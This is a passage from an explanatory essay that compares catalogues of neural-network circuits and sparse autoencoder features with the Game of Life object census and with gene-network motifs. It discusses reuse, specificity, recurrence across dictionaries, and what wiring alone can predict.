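Suppose three examples have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. The units a, b and c each appear in at least half of the circuits, so S = {a, b, c}. S covers 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of the units in the three circuits, and reuse is 67%.

To measure specificity, they ablated each task circuit and tested the model on 200 new examples per task. Write Δ(A, B) for the accuracy that task A loses when they ablate the circuit of task B. Then:

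specificity gap of A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks

If addition loses 60 points when its own circuit is removed and an average of 40 when another task's circuit is removed instead, its gap is 20 points. A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit lowers a task's score about as much as removing its own.

Li and Subramani ran every experiment with two attribution methods. Both estimate the effect of swapping a unit's activity between the original and the altered prompt. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the model's sensitivity to the unit over several points between the two prompts. RelP (relevance patching) calculates that sensitivity in one pass through a simplified version of the model. The last row of the table compares ablating the task circuit with ablating an equal number of random units of the same type.

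| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Extra loss compared with random units (share of original accuracy) | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |

Component circuits are consistent but barely specific, while neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent. Li and Subramani found similar results when they replaced a unit's activity with its average instead of with zero.

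Reuse is high in the Gemma models partly because they have few MLP blocks to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a component circuit has 24 units, nearly all of which are MLP blocks for addition under EAP-IG. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so such circuits are almost bound to be consistent and unspecific. Each block contains 9,216 neurons, and naming the block doesn't show which of them matter. The small number of blocks can't be the whole explanation, because in Llama 3.2 3B at least half of each task circuit consists of attention heads, and the average gap is still about zero.

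A unit with low specificity can still be worth cataloguing. The glider's entry is valuable because gliders occur in many Life patterns. Li and Subramani suggest that models may build parts that serve many tasks, and an entry for such a part has to describe its general function. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to all six task circuits. Three are attention heads, one of which sends most of its attention to the start of the text. The other 14 are MLP blocks, whose function Li and Subramani leave to future work.

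The neuron results have a different problem, low coverage. Ablating the recurring neurons hurts performance on the right task, but they make up only a few percent of a typical example's circuit. A catalogue of them would leave out most of what the attribution method identifies as important on any given input.

Sparse autoencoder features did not resolve the conflict in Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tried them. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, but most of the improvement came from addition, and specificity was about the same. The feature circuits were a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, which would shorten the catalogue, but the autoencoders left 6% to 53% of the variation in activity unexplained, depending on the layer.

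Units that recur across examples of a task may not be the ones that determine the answer. In indirect object identification, ablating the 256 features common to the examples left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each example's own top features made the correct name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template and that the features identifying the name vary from example to example.

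The two attribution methods also often selected different circuits. For the same task, only 23% of the components and 16% of the neurons that either method selected appeared in both circuits. Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks had 56% in common, so changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. Ablating the components chosen by RelP did little more damage than ablating random ones, so this disagreement is hard to defend with Dennett's point that two people could find different patterns in the same data and both predict well.

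The study covers only short answers and models of up to 4 billion parameters. Li and Subramani acknowledge that larger models might have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

### A shared core of features

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, which studies how models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, represent toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. For each concept, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the residual stream. They then built attribution graphs, which trace the transcoder features that contribute to the probe's score on a particular prompt. The peripheral features varied from prompt to prompt, but the graphs shared a core. Across 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

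This is evidence that some features recur, but it only partly addresses the problem that Li and Subramani found. The figure of 6 to 21 is relative to chance and does not measure how much of each graph the core covers. If a random feature appeared in 1% of graphs, a core feature might appear in only 6%. Choosing the best predictors also favors features that recur, since a feature found in one prompt cannot predict scores across many.

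Some of the core may also reflect the type of prompt rather than the concept, as with the sentence template. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative text. The toxicity core looks more useful, because one of its main features is active on insults about mental ability and appears in about half of the prompts. For reasoning, Palit and colleagues found one feature in 71 prompts that never appeared in the comparison prompts, but the relevant markers varied too much between prompts to make a stable predictor.

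The core also explains a probe's score, which is not the same as the model's behavior. When Palit and colleagues ablated the features that appeared only in the toxicity probe's graphs, the average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the model's next token never changed. Ablating the features that appeared only in the next-token graphs changed that token every time but barely changed the score. A catalogue of probe features could therefore help forecast whether a model will register an insult, yet give no indication of how it will reply.

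## Counting the entries and checking that they recur elsewhere

After choosing a unit, a cataloguer can count how often each entry occurs. The counts show which entries are common and let the cataloguer estimate how much the catalogue leaves out. If the same entries occur in other systems, much of the work can be reused there. Counting is easiest to follow in the Game of Life, where volunteers have recorded quadrillions of objects.

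### A census of random starts

Catagolue is an online census of the objects that arise by chance in Life. Adam P. Goucher started it in February 2015, and volunteers supply the computing power. By June 2, 2026, it covered about 587 trillion random starting positions, known as soups, and 7.3 quadrillion objects of 553,848 types, according to LifeWiki's *Catagolue/Snippet*, a page in the Life community's encyclopedia. Each volunteer runs a program that repeats four steps:

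1. Fill a 16-by-16 square at random, with each cell equally likely to be live or dead, on an otherwise empty plane.
2. Run the rules until only stable, repeating, traveling or steadily growing patterns remain.
3. Separate these remains into individual objects.
4. Give each object a code based on its shape and behavior, and add it to the count for that code.

The program derives each soup from a short text string, so anyone can regenerate it. Other volunteers check new results before they enter the census.

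The third step again involves choosing what counts as one object. Life has several spaceships larger than the glider, and they sometimes fly side by side. According to Goucher's notes in LifeWiki's *Hacking apgsearch*, the program counts such a pair as two objects if neither affects the other and as one if they interact.

The totals combine two kinds of run. Runs on an ordinary processor count everything a soup leaves behind. Runs on a graphics processor are faster, but they pass a soup on for a full count only if it does something unusual, such as failing to settle within 21,000 ticks, according to LifeWiki's *apgsearch*. Dividing all the objects by all the soups therefore gives too low an average, about 12 per soup. Catagolue's figures from March 2025 give about 22.

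A few types of object dominate the counts. Nathaniel Johnston ran an earlier census from 2009 to 2011, using 20-by-20 soups, and LifeWiki's *The Online Life-Like CA Soup Search* preserves the results. Of about 175 billion objects, 31% were blocks, 29% blinkers, 16% beehives and 9% gliders. Those four types and five small still patterns (loaves, boats, ships, tubs and ponds) made up 99% of all objects.

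The remaining types form a long tail. Blinkers make up 99% of the oscillators in Catagolue, while the pentadecathlon, which repeats every 15 ticks, accounts for one in about 380,000, according to LifeWiki's *List of common oscillators*. Gliders make up 99.8% of the spaceships, and the loafer, which moves one cell every seven ticks, accounts for less than one in 200 trillion, according to LifeWiki's *List of natural spaceships*.

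### Estimating what is missing

A census can be used to estimate its own gaps. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a sample contains N objects, and N₁ types have appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next object is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N

To see why, we can remove one object at random from the sample and treat it as the next one to arrive. Its type is missing from the rest only if it was the sole example, and the chance of this is exactly N₁ / N.

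Suppose someone examines 100 stationary objects and finds 40 blocks, 30 blinkers, 18 beehives, six loaves, three boats, one ship, one tub and one pond. Three types have appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next object will be of a new type is 3%, though an estimate based on three objects is rough. In Johnston's census, these eight types made up 98.9% of stationary objects, so the true chance is about 1.1%.

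In a large census, the rate of new discoveries measures coverage directly. Catagolue listed 533,161 types in October 2024. Five months and 267 trillion objects later, it listed 542,283, which is one new type for every 29 billion objects. By this measure, the listed types account for almost everything that random soups produce. Applied in reverse, the rule implies that roughly 235,000 types, more than 40% of the list, had appeared only once.

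The method estimates how often missing types will turn up, not how many exist. Catagolue contains 12,936 types of still pattern with exactly 30 live cells, according to LifeWiki's *Catagolue/Stats*. More than 900 million are possible, but a person who runs random soups will hardly ever see one of the missing types.

### How gaps compound

A small gap in a catalogue can matter when a forecast depends on many events. If the catalogue covers 99% of events and the events are independent, the chance that it covers all n events is 0.99ⁿ. For 50 events, this is about 60%. Raising coverage to 99.9% increases the chance to about 95%.

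The nine common types in Johnston's census covered 99% of objects, but an average soup left 27 objects. If those objects were independent, only about 76% of soups would leave only objects of those nine types.

Treating gaps as independent is a simplification. If they tend to occur together, more runs are fully covered and the rest have more gaps. In the extreme case, all the uncovered events fall in 1% of runs and the other 99% have none. An uncovered event doesn't always spoil a forecast, since a rare still pattern in a far corner may never touch anything else. But a single gap can be serious, as the missing domain was for dens4.

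### Patterns that random starts do not produce

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next object will come from the same source as the sample, so it doesn't cover patterns that people build on purpose. The Gosper glider gun, which emits a glider every 30 ticks, has been famous since the early 1970s, but as of March 2025 it had never appeared in an asymmetric random soup, according to LifeWiki's *Natural*.

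Oscillators are a more systematic example. Brown and colleagues proved in 2023 that oscillators in Life can have any period, but someone who knew Life only from the census would conclude that nearly all of them repeat every two ticks and that most long periods do not occur.

For periods of 43 or more, their proof uses a device that Mike Playle found in 2013. The Snark is a small group of still patterns that turns a glider through 90 degrees and then recovers, provided the next glider arrives at least 43 ticks later. Four Snarks can send a glider around a rectangle with sides of n and m diagonal steps. A glider takes four ticks per step, and each reflection adds two ticks, so one lap takes

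4 × (2n + 2m) + 4 × 2 = 8(n + m + 1) ticks

With eight evenly spaced gliders in the loop, each one reaches the next one's position after n + m + 1 ticks, so the pattern repeats. For a period of 100, n = 49 and m = 50 work. Patterns with shorter periods had to be discovered individually, many with specialized search programs, and the last two periods, 19 and 41, were found in 2023.

Brown and colleagues describe random starts as essentially the only way to find small, long-period oscillators in which few cells stay fixed. Each method finds patterns that the other misses. The same may be true of language models. People who try to make a model misbehave choose their prompts deliberately, so a library compiled from ordinary text could score very well on its own measure of coverage and still lack the entries that matter for an attack.

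### Small changes to the rule

The counts also depend on the rule. In Pedestrian Life, a dead cell comes alive if it has three live neighbors, as in Life, or eight. In Grounded Life, it needs three or five. Catagolue has a census of each, and the following shares come from LifeWiki's *OCA:Pedestrian Life/List of common objects* and *OCA:Grounded Life/List of common objects*.

| Object | Life | Pedestrian Life | Grounded Life |
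|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 30.9% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Blinker | 28.7% | 12.9% | 53.3% |
| Beehive | 16.4% | 20.2% | absent |
| Glider | 8.8% | 11.1% | absent |
| Loaf | 4.8% | 5.9% | absent |
| Boat | 4.5% | 5.1% | absent |
| Ship | 3.1% | 4.1% | 0.4% |

In Pedestrian Life, every object in the table still exists and behaves as before, but the blinker's share falls by more than half. The shares of rarer objects change much more. A still pattern called loaf siamese loaf becomes 66 times as common, and the share of the pulsar, an oscillator that repeats every three ticks, falls by 99.7%.

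The pulsar's entry needs no correction, since the pattern works under both rules, but its frequency changes. Pulsars commonly develop from a pair of hollow three-by-three squares. The dead cell in the middle of each square has eight live neighbors, so it comes alive in Pedestrian Life, and most patterns that would have become pulsars probably become something else.

Grounded Life removes some entries altogether. A beehive, for example, encloses two dead cells, each with five live neighbors. Under the new rule both cells come alive, so the beehive is no longer stable.

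A neural network's rule changes whenever its developers train it further. Afterward, some entries in a library may still be correct but need new frequencies, and others may no longer apply. The only way to tell which is to check them again.

### The universality claim

Retraining a network from scratch is a larger change, because the new network starts from different random weights and may perform just as well with different internal parts. In *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits nevertheless form across models and tasks, which they called universality. Their main examples were units in several image networks that detect curves or boundaries between fine and coarse texture. They described the claim as speculative and the evidence as anecdotal. They suggested that if universality were true, researchers could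 compile something like a periodic table of visual features and apply findings from one network to others.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues tested the idea in language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They ran five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights on 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they looked for one in each of the other models that was active on the same tokens. With so many candidates, some matches will arise by chance, so they compared the results with a baseline in which they randomly mixed the other model's neurons. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had clear counterparts.

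Most of the universal neurons had a recognizable function, such as responding to a particular letter or position in the text. This suggests that recurrence helps identify entries worth having. But a library of universal neurons would leave out at least 95% of the neurons in each model.

### The modular addition dispute

Whether two networks contain the same mechanism can depend on how abstractly researchers describe it. The best-studied case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out its method. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and uses trigonometric identities to add the angles. It does this at several frequencies, with the numbers going around the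 circle at a different rate for each, and combines the results.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the Clock, and in *The Clock and the Pizza* they reported that some networks use another, the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a 12-hour face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, as do 0 and 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies toward 2. The midpoint of 7 and 9, which also add up to 4 on the clock face, lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. Each possible answer therefore has its own line through the center. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 0 and 6, because their midpoint is the center, and the network has to compensate with other frequencies. Modest changes to the network's design or starting weights could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks used both.

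Even networks that use the same method can differ in detail. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied a broader set of such tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They could characterize the whole family of circuits that networks learn, but which of these circuits a particular network learned was arbitrary.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the known solutions are all versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under that theorem, a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of numbers spaced roughly evenly around the circle, and several groups together single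 out one answer.

This account keeps the claim of universality by making the catalogue entry more general, but a more general entry supports fewer predictions. It lets us predict that a trained network will add correctly, but not for which pairs of numbers the network's output is least certain. Those pairs depend on whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm and on its particular frequencies.

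### Dictionaries trained on the same data

Most libraries for larger language models consist of sparse autoencoder features. Because the autoencoder is itself a trained network, recurrence has to be checked even within a single model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights.

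Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that writes it back into the reconstruction. For each kind of direction, Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

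In Pythia 160M, a small model, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia. On average, 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight.

This last figure can be read like the Good-Turing estimate. Someone who has trained eight dictionaries should expect about 35% of the features in a ninth to be new, compared with one object in 29 billion for Catagolue. The share of new features fell slowly as dictionaries were added, and the best-fitting curve leveled off above zero.

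Some of the unshared features can be interpreted. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated test found this description accurate. Its closest partner in the other dictionary was active on fragments of words. However, a good description is weak evidence by itself, because autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also produce features with plausible descriptions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason for caution.

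### Which features recur

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. Many recurred in almost every dictionary, and a smaller group in almost none. The 75% figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's but does not contradict it, because the model, layer and dictionary size were all different, and a match required only the writing directions to be similar.

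Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effect of removing some of the stable features with that of removing four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

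Unstable features may still reflect something real. They did not recur individually, but the region of activity they covered as a group did. Maps can locate the same places using axes that point in different directions, and the choice of axes can be arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each dictionary similarly uses its own axes within a shared region. If so, the region could be a better catalogue entry than the features.

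They also built new dictionaries by pooling features from many runs and keeping those that recurred most. After brief further training, the new dictionaries reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as ordinary ones. A library can therefore become more reproducible without losing much coverage.

Whether entries recur also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with far less data, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that individual entries would recur after retraining.

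Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest recent case for stable entries. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, only a few of which are active on any input. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small to hold all these features will recover the most common ones first. Larger dictionaries should keep those features and add rarer ones, much as a longer census of Life keeps the block and adds rarer patterns.

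Peng and colleagues tested whether features recur across dictionaries for two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the features in 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. When they trained dictionaries on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. Most directions found by principal component analysis, an older method used as a baseline, had no match.

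They also found that some broad features disappear as dictionaries grow, then return. One feature of a small dictionary tracked the prefix "a". Medium-sized dictionaries split it into features for "ab", "ap" and so on, and the broad feature returned in the largest ones. The splitting stopped when the smaller dictionaries could use more features at once, so some of the instability other researchers have seen may come from allowing too few features at once.

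These results are consistent with each other if common features are stable and rare ones are not. That would explain why Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries, which contain more rare features. But frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because many of their unshared features were active more often than features that all nine dictionaries shared.

All of these studies compared dictionaries for the same model. There is less evidence that individual features recur across different models. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Michael Lan and others, which found that features span similar spaces even in different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work from 2025 that identified corresponding features in models with different architectures. Similar spaces would help researchers build a library for a new model, but the researchers would still have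 to check each entry in that model.

### What feature dictionaries leave out

Even a dictionary of stable features can miss much of the model's activity. In the Gemma dictionaries that Li and Subramani used, the unexplained share of the variation in activity differed widely between layers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported that dictionaries of up to 34 million features left at most 35% of the variation in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet unexplained.

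Other measures give higher scores. Researchers often replace a layer's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. On this scale, 100% means no worse than the original model, and 0% means as bad as replacing the activity with zeros. One of Ghosh and colleagues' reference dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B scored 99.5%. But zeroing a whole layer is so destructive that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well. That dictionary's descriptions also weren't short, since it used about 1,290 active features per token to describe a list of 2,304 numbers.

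The gaps are also uneven. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but that their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training data, so a forecast about a rarely mentioned subject would have to rely on the part of the library with the most missing entries.

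## Establishing what each entry does

A census can show that a structure is common without showing what it does. In the Game of Life, anyone can find out by placing the structure on an empty grid and running the rules. Living cells and neural networks have no equivalent of an empty grid, because every part keeps exchanging signals with other parts. Biologists who mapped gene networks in the early 2000s hoped frequency itself would point to function, since evolution might keep and reuse useful wiring patterns.

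### Finding network motifs

A gene network records which genes control which others. Some genes carry the instructions for transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA near other genes and raise or lower the rate at which the cell uses them. In a diagram of the network, each gene is a node, and an arrow runs from the gene for a transcription factor to every gene that factor regulates.

Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, searched for small patterns of arrows in gene networks, food webs, electronic circuits, web pages and the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. For each network, they did the following:

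1. They counted every connected pattern of three or four nodes. There are 13 possible patterns of three nodes and 199 of four.
2. They generated randomized networks, usually 1,000, in which every node kept its numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows, and counted the patterns in those.
3. They expressed the difference between the real and randomized counts as a z-score:

z = (real count − average randomized count) / standard deviation of the randomized counts

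One way to randomize a network is to repeatedly swap the targets of two arrows. Suppose X regulates Y, X and Y both regulate Z, and elsewhere A regulates B. Replacing the arrows X → Z and A → B with X → B and A → Z breaks up the pattern among X, Y and Z, but every gene keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing arrows. Keeping these numbers matters because a gene that regulates dozens of others will belong to many patterns however the arrows are arranged. For patterns of four nodes, Milo and colleagues also preserved the counts of three-node patterns, so that a pattern could not qualify as a motif just because it contained a common smaller one.

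The pattern among X, Y and Z is called a feed-forward loop. The gene network of the bacterium *E. coli*, as known at the time, had 424 nodes, 519 arrows and 40 feed-forward loops. The randomized versions averaged 7 loops, with a standard deviation of 3. These rounded figures give a z-score of (40 − 7) / 3 = 11, and the published value is 10. The other pattern in the first rows of the table is the bi-fan, in which two genes both regulate the same two other genes.

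| Network | Pattern | Real count | Randomized count | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | feed-forward loop | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| *E. coli* genes | bi-fan | 203 | 47 ± 12 | 13 |
| Yeast genes | feed-forward loop | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| Yeast genes | bi-fan | 1,812 | 300 ± 40 | 41 |
| Worm neurons | feed-forward loop | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| St. Martin food web | chain of three species | 469 | 450 ± 10 | not significant |

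A pattern counted as a network motif if fewer than 1% of randomized networks had at least as many copies and if it occurred at least four times with no nodes shared between those copies. Only the feed-forward loop and the bi-fan qualified in the two gene networks. A raw count alone is not enough. The food web has 469 chains in which one species eats a second, which eats a third, but random feeding links would produce almost as many.

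Milo and colleagues acknowledged that their method would miss a pattern that was important but rare. They also suggested that the feed-forward loop switches on its output only when the input signal persists, but counting how often the loop appears could not establish this.

### Whether the comparison was fair

A z-score shows only that the real network differs from the randomized ones. Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, objected that it can differ for reasons unrelated to function. In the worm, neurons tend to connect to their neighbors. If one neuron lies close to two others, those two probably lie close to each other, so triangles of connections are common. Randomizing the network by swapping the ends of arrows ignores distance and destroys these clusters.

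To demonstrate the problem, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues built a network of 900 nodes on a 30-by-30 grid. They connected nodes at random, with closer nodes more likely to be connected. No pattern in this network had a function. Yet when they compared it with 2,000 randomized versions, three patterns that Milo and colleagues had reported as motifs in the worm had z-scores above 2.

They also grew networks one node at a time, with each new node tending to connect to nodes that already had many connections. The feed-forward loop was significantly common when arrows ran from older nodes to newer ones and significantly rare when the arrows had random directions, although neither procedure selected for or against it.

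Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to comment on "network motifs"*. Two of them, Itzkovitz and Alon, gave a fuller answer in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, where they calculated which patterns arise when the chance of a connection depends only on distance. In a large network of this kind, every pattern with at least as many connections as nodes becomes a motif, whereas most real networks have only some of these motifs. Distance also fixes certain ratios. There should be three feed-forward loops for every feedback loop (in which X leads to Y, Y to Z and Z back to X), however quickly the chance of a connection falls with distance, but the worm has 22 for every one.

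The worm's wiring also has a preferred direction, because signals travel from sensory neurons, mostly in the head, to motor neurons. When Itzkovitz and Alon added a strong directional bias to the model, it matched several ratios in the full wiring diagram, although it could not explain the many two-way connections. The model failed for the network that Milo and colleagues had analyzed, which includes only strong connections (those with at least five synapses). For one pair of four-neuron patterns, the model predicts a ratio of 0.8, while the actual ratio is 0.84 in the full diagram and 0.08 in the network of strong connections.

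These results show that simple geometry can't fully explain the worm's motifs, but not that the motifs are useful, since some other process without selection might fit better. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues themselves considered a distance-based null model unsuitable for gene networks, so the objection there depends on how the network grew.

The signs of the arrows provide separate evidence. Each of the three arrows in a feed-forward loop can stand for activation or repression, which gives eight versions. *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization* reports that all eight are equally stable structures, but only two are abundant in *E. coli* and yeast. A rule about where arrows fall cannot by itself explain why those two are more common, although a difference in the overall numbers of activating and repressing arrows could explain part of it.

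Selection for a function can produce motifs, at least in simulations. In *Motifs emerge from function in model gene regulatory networks* (2011), Burda, Krzywicki and colleagues randomly mutated model networks of 16 genes and favored changes that brought a network closer to a required behavior. They then removed interactions one at a time to find the essential ones. Networks that had to hold several steady states contained many pairs of genes that repressed each other and activated themselves. Networks that had to cycle through a sequence of states contained many patterns like the bi-fan. Since selection for a function and growth without such selection can both make a pattern common, a pattern's frequency is at most a reason to investigate it.

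Schwarze and Porter (2020), in *Motifs for Processes on Networks*, start from the dynamics, so they don't need to choose a null model or generate randomized networks. They distinguish a structure motif, which is a small wiring pattern, from a process motif, which is a set of routes that signals take along the wiring. In their main example, random fluctuations spread through a network, and two nodes tend to rise and fall together when fluctuations reach both from a shared source. Each pair of routes from a source adds a calculable amount to this tendency, and summing these amounts shows how much a wiring pattern contributes. The calculation requires the equations that govern the nodes.

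### How a feed-forward loop delays its output

For the feed-forward loop, those equations are simple enough to solve by hand. In the best-known version, X and Y are both activators, and the cell makes Z only when both are active. This is the coherent feed-forward loop with an AND gate. It is coherent because the direct path from X to Z and the path through Y push Z in the same direction. Kashtan, Itzkovitz and colleagues, in *Topological Generalizations of network motifs*, use a model that reduces to the following when there is one output:

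dY/dt = F(X, T₁) − αY

dZ/dt = F(X, T₂) × F(Y, T₃) − αZ

The first term in each equation is production, and the second is loss at rate α. T₁, T₂ and T₃ are activation thresholds, and F(U, T) equals 1 when U is above T and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two F terms creates the AND gate, because the product is 1 only if both terms are 1.

Suppose X switches on at time 0 after a long period off. Y then rises toward its maximum, Ymax:

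Y(t) = Ymax × (1 − e^(−αt))

Production of Z has to wait until Y reaches T₃. Setting Y(t) equal to T₃ and solving for t gives the delay:

τ = −(1/α) × ln(1 − T₃/Ymax)

When X switches off, F(X, T₂) falls to 0 at once. The product is then 0 no matter how much Y remains, so production of Z stops without delay.

For example, if Y has a half-life of 30 minutes and T₃ is half of Ymax, the delay is one half-life, or 30 minutes.

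| X is on for | Y at the end, as a share of Ymax | Production of Z |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 37% | none |
| 50 minutes | 69% | from minute 30 to minute 50 |
| 20 minutes, then another 20 after a 10-minute gap | 56% | last 5 minutes of the second pulse |

The loop responds to a lasting signal but not to a brief one. The last row shows that it also has a short memory, since some Y from the first pulse remains when the second begins.

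In 2003, Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon tested the predicted asymmetry in the genes that let *E. coli* digest the sugar arabinose. X was the protein CRP, which becomes active when glucose is scarce, and Y was AraC, which responds to arabinose. They kept arabinose present, switched the chemical signal for CRP on and off, and tracked the output with a fluorescent protein. When the signal came on, the arabinose genes responded about 20 minutes later than the genes for digesting lactose, which CRP also controls but without a feed-forward loop. There was no lag when the signal went off.

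With an OR gate, where either X or Y is enough to activate Z, the delay comes when X switches off. Z starts immediately but continues after X is off until Y decays below its threshold, which takes (1/α) × ln(Ymax/T₃), again 30 minutes in the example. Kalir, Mangan and Alon found this behavior in 2005 in the genes for the bacterium's flagella, the rotating filaments it swims with. There the effects of the two activators add up, and the loop kept the genes active for a while after the first signal had gone. The arabinose and flagella genes have the same diagram of arrows but opposite delays, so a forecaster could not tell from the diagram alone which delay to expect.

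### When wiring does not determine behavior

Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, found the same problem with the bi-fan. They modeled five variants based on examples from yeast, using about 30 differential equations to describe how transcription factors bind to DNA and the cell makes proteins. Some variants included repression, and two consisted entirely of activators but combined them differently. They tested each variant with steady signals, simultaneous one-hour pulses and pulses in sequence.

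With steady signals, one variant passed its two inputs straight through to its outputs. The two variants made only of activators behaved like an AND gate and an OR gate. The size and timing of the responses to pulses also depended on the reaction rates. Ingram and colleagues concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behavior and that a list of such modules is not enough to predict what a cell will do.

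Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, tested whether a circuit's wiring determines its function, meaning the pattern of gene activity it produces. In nearly 17 million model circuits of three genes, circuits with the same wiring could produce at least 12 different patterns and in some cases nearly 30,000. Most patterns could also come from more than one wiring diagram, so a circuit's function usually does not reveal its wiring either. However, far fewer designs were suitable when a circuit had to perform several functions. Wiring may therefore be more informative about circuits that perform several functions.

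Control is a stricter test, because steering a system requires knowing how it will respond. Gates and Rocha (2015), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, examined two methods that use only the wiring to predict which nodes must be controlled. For the feed-forward loop, both methods predict that controlling X is enough. Gates and Rocha tested this with Boolean networks, in which each gene is on or off and follows a fixed logical rule. Y has one input and therefore four possible rules, while Z has two inputs and 16 possible rules, so there are 4 × 16 = 64 networks with the same wiring.

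Full control means that someone who can flip X at will can move the network from any of its eight states to any other. Only eight of the 64 networks allowed this. Many of the 64 contain a rule that ignores one or more inputs, but even among the 20 in which every arrow matters, only four allowed full control.

The AND gate shows how control can fail. Suppose Y copies the previous state of X, and Z comes on only if X and Y were both on a step earlier. If Y is off now, X was off a step earlier, so Z is off too. Flipping X can never produce a state with Y off and Z on. If Z instead comes on when exactly one of X and Y was on, flipping X can produce all eight states.

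Most users don't need full control. A doctor might only want to move a cell from a diseased state to a healthy one. In these models, that means moving between attractors, the states or cycles in which a network settles. Gates and Rocha tested both kinds of control in a ring of three genes that also regulate themselves. Controlling one gene failed to give full control in 77% of the 4,096 possible networks. When they required only movement between attractors, it still failed in 65% of the networks with more than one attractor.

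### Recording parameters and context

All three studies treat the wiring diagram as the whole catalogue entry. Defenders of network motifs can answer that an entry may also record the gate, the signs of the arrows and the thresholds. The formula for the delay is such an entry, with a value of T₃ to be filled in for each copy of the loop. Kashtan and colleagues found that many feed-forward loops in *E. coli* share the same X and Y and differ only in their outputs. If three output genes have thresholds at 25%, 50% and 75% of Ymax and Y again has a half-life of 30 minutes, they will switch on after about 12, 30 and 60 minutes. Measurements showed that the flagella genes switch on in a sequence like this, which follows the order in which the cell assembles the parts of the motor.

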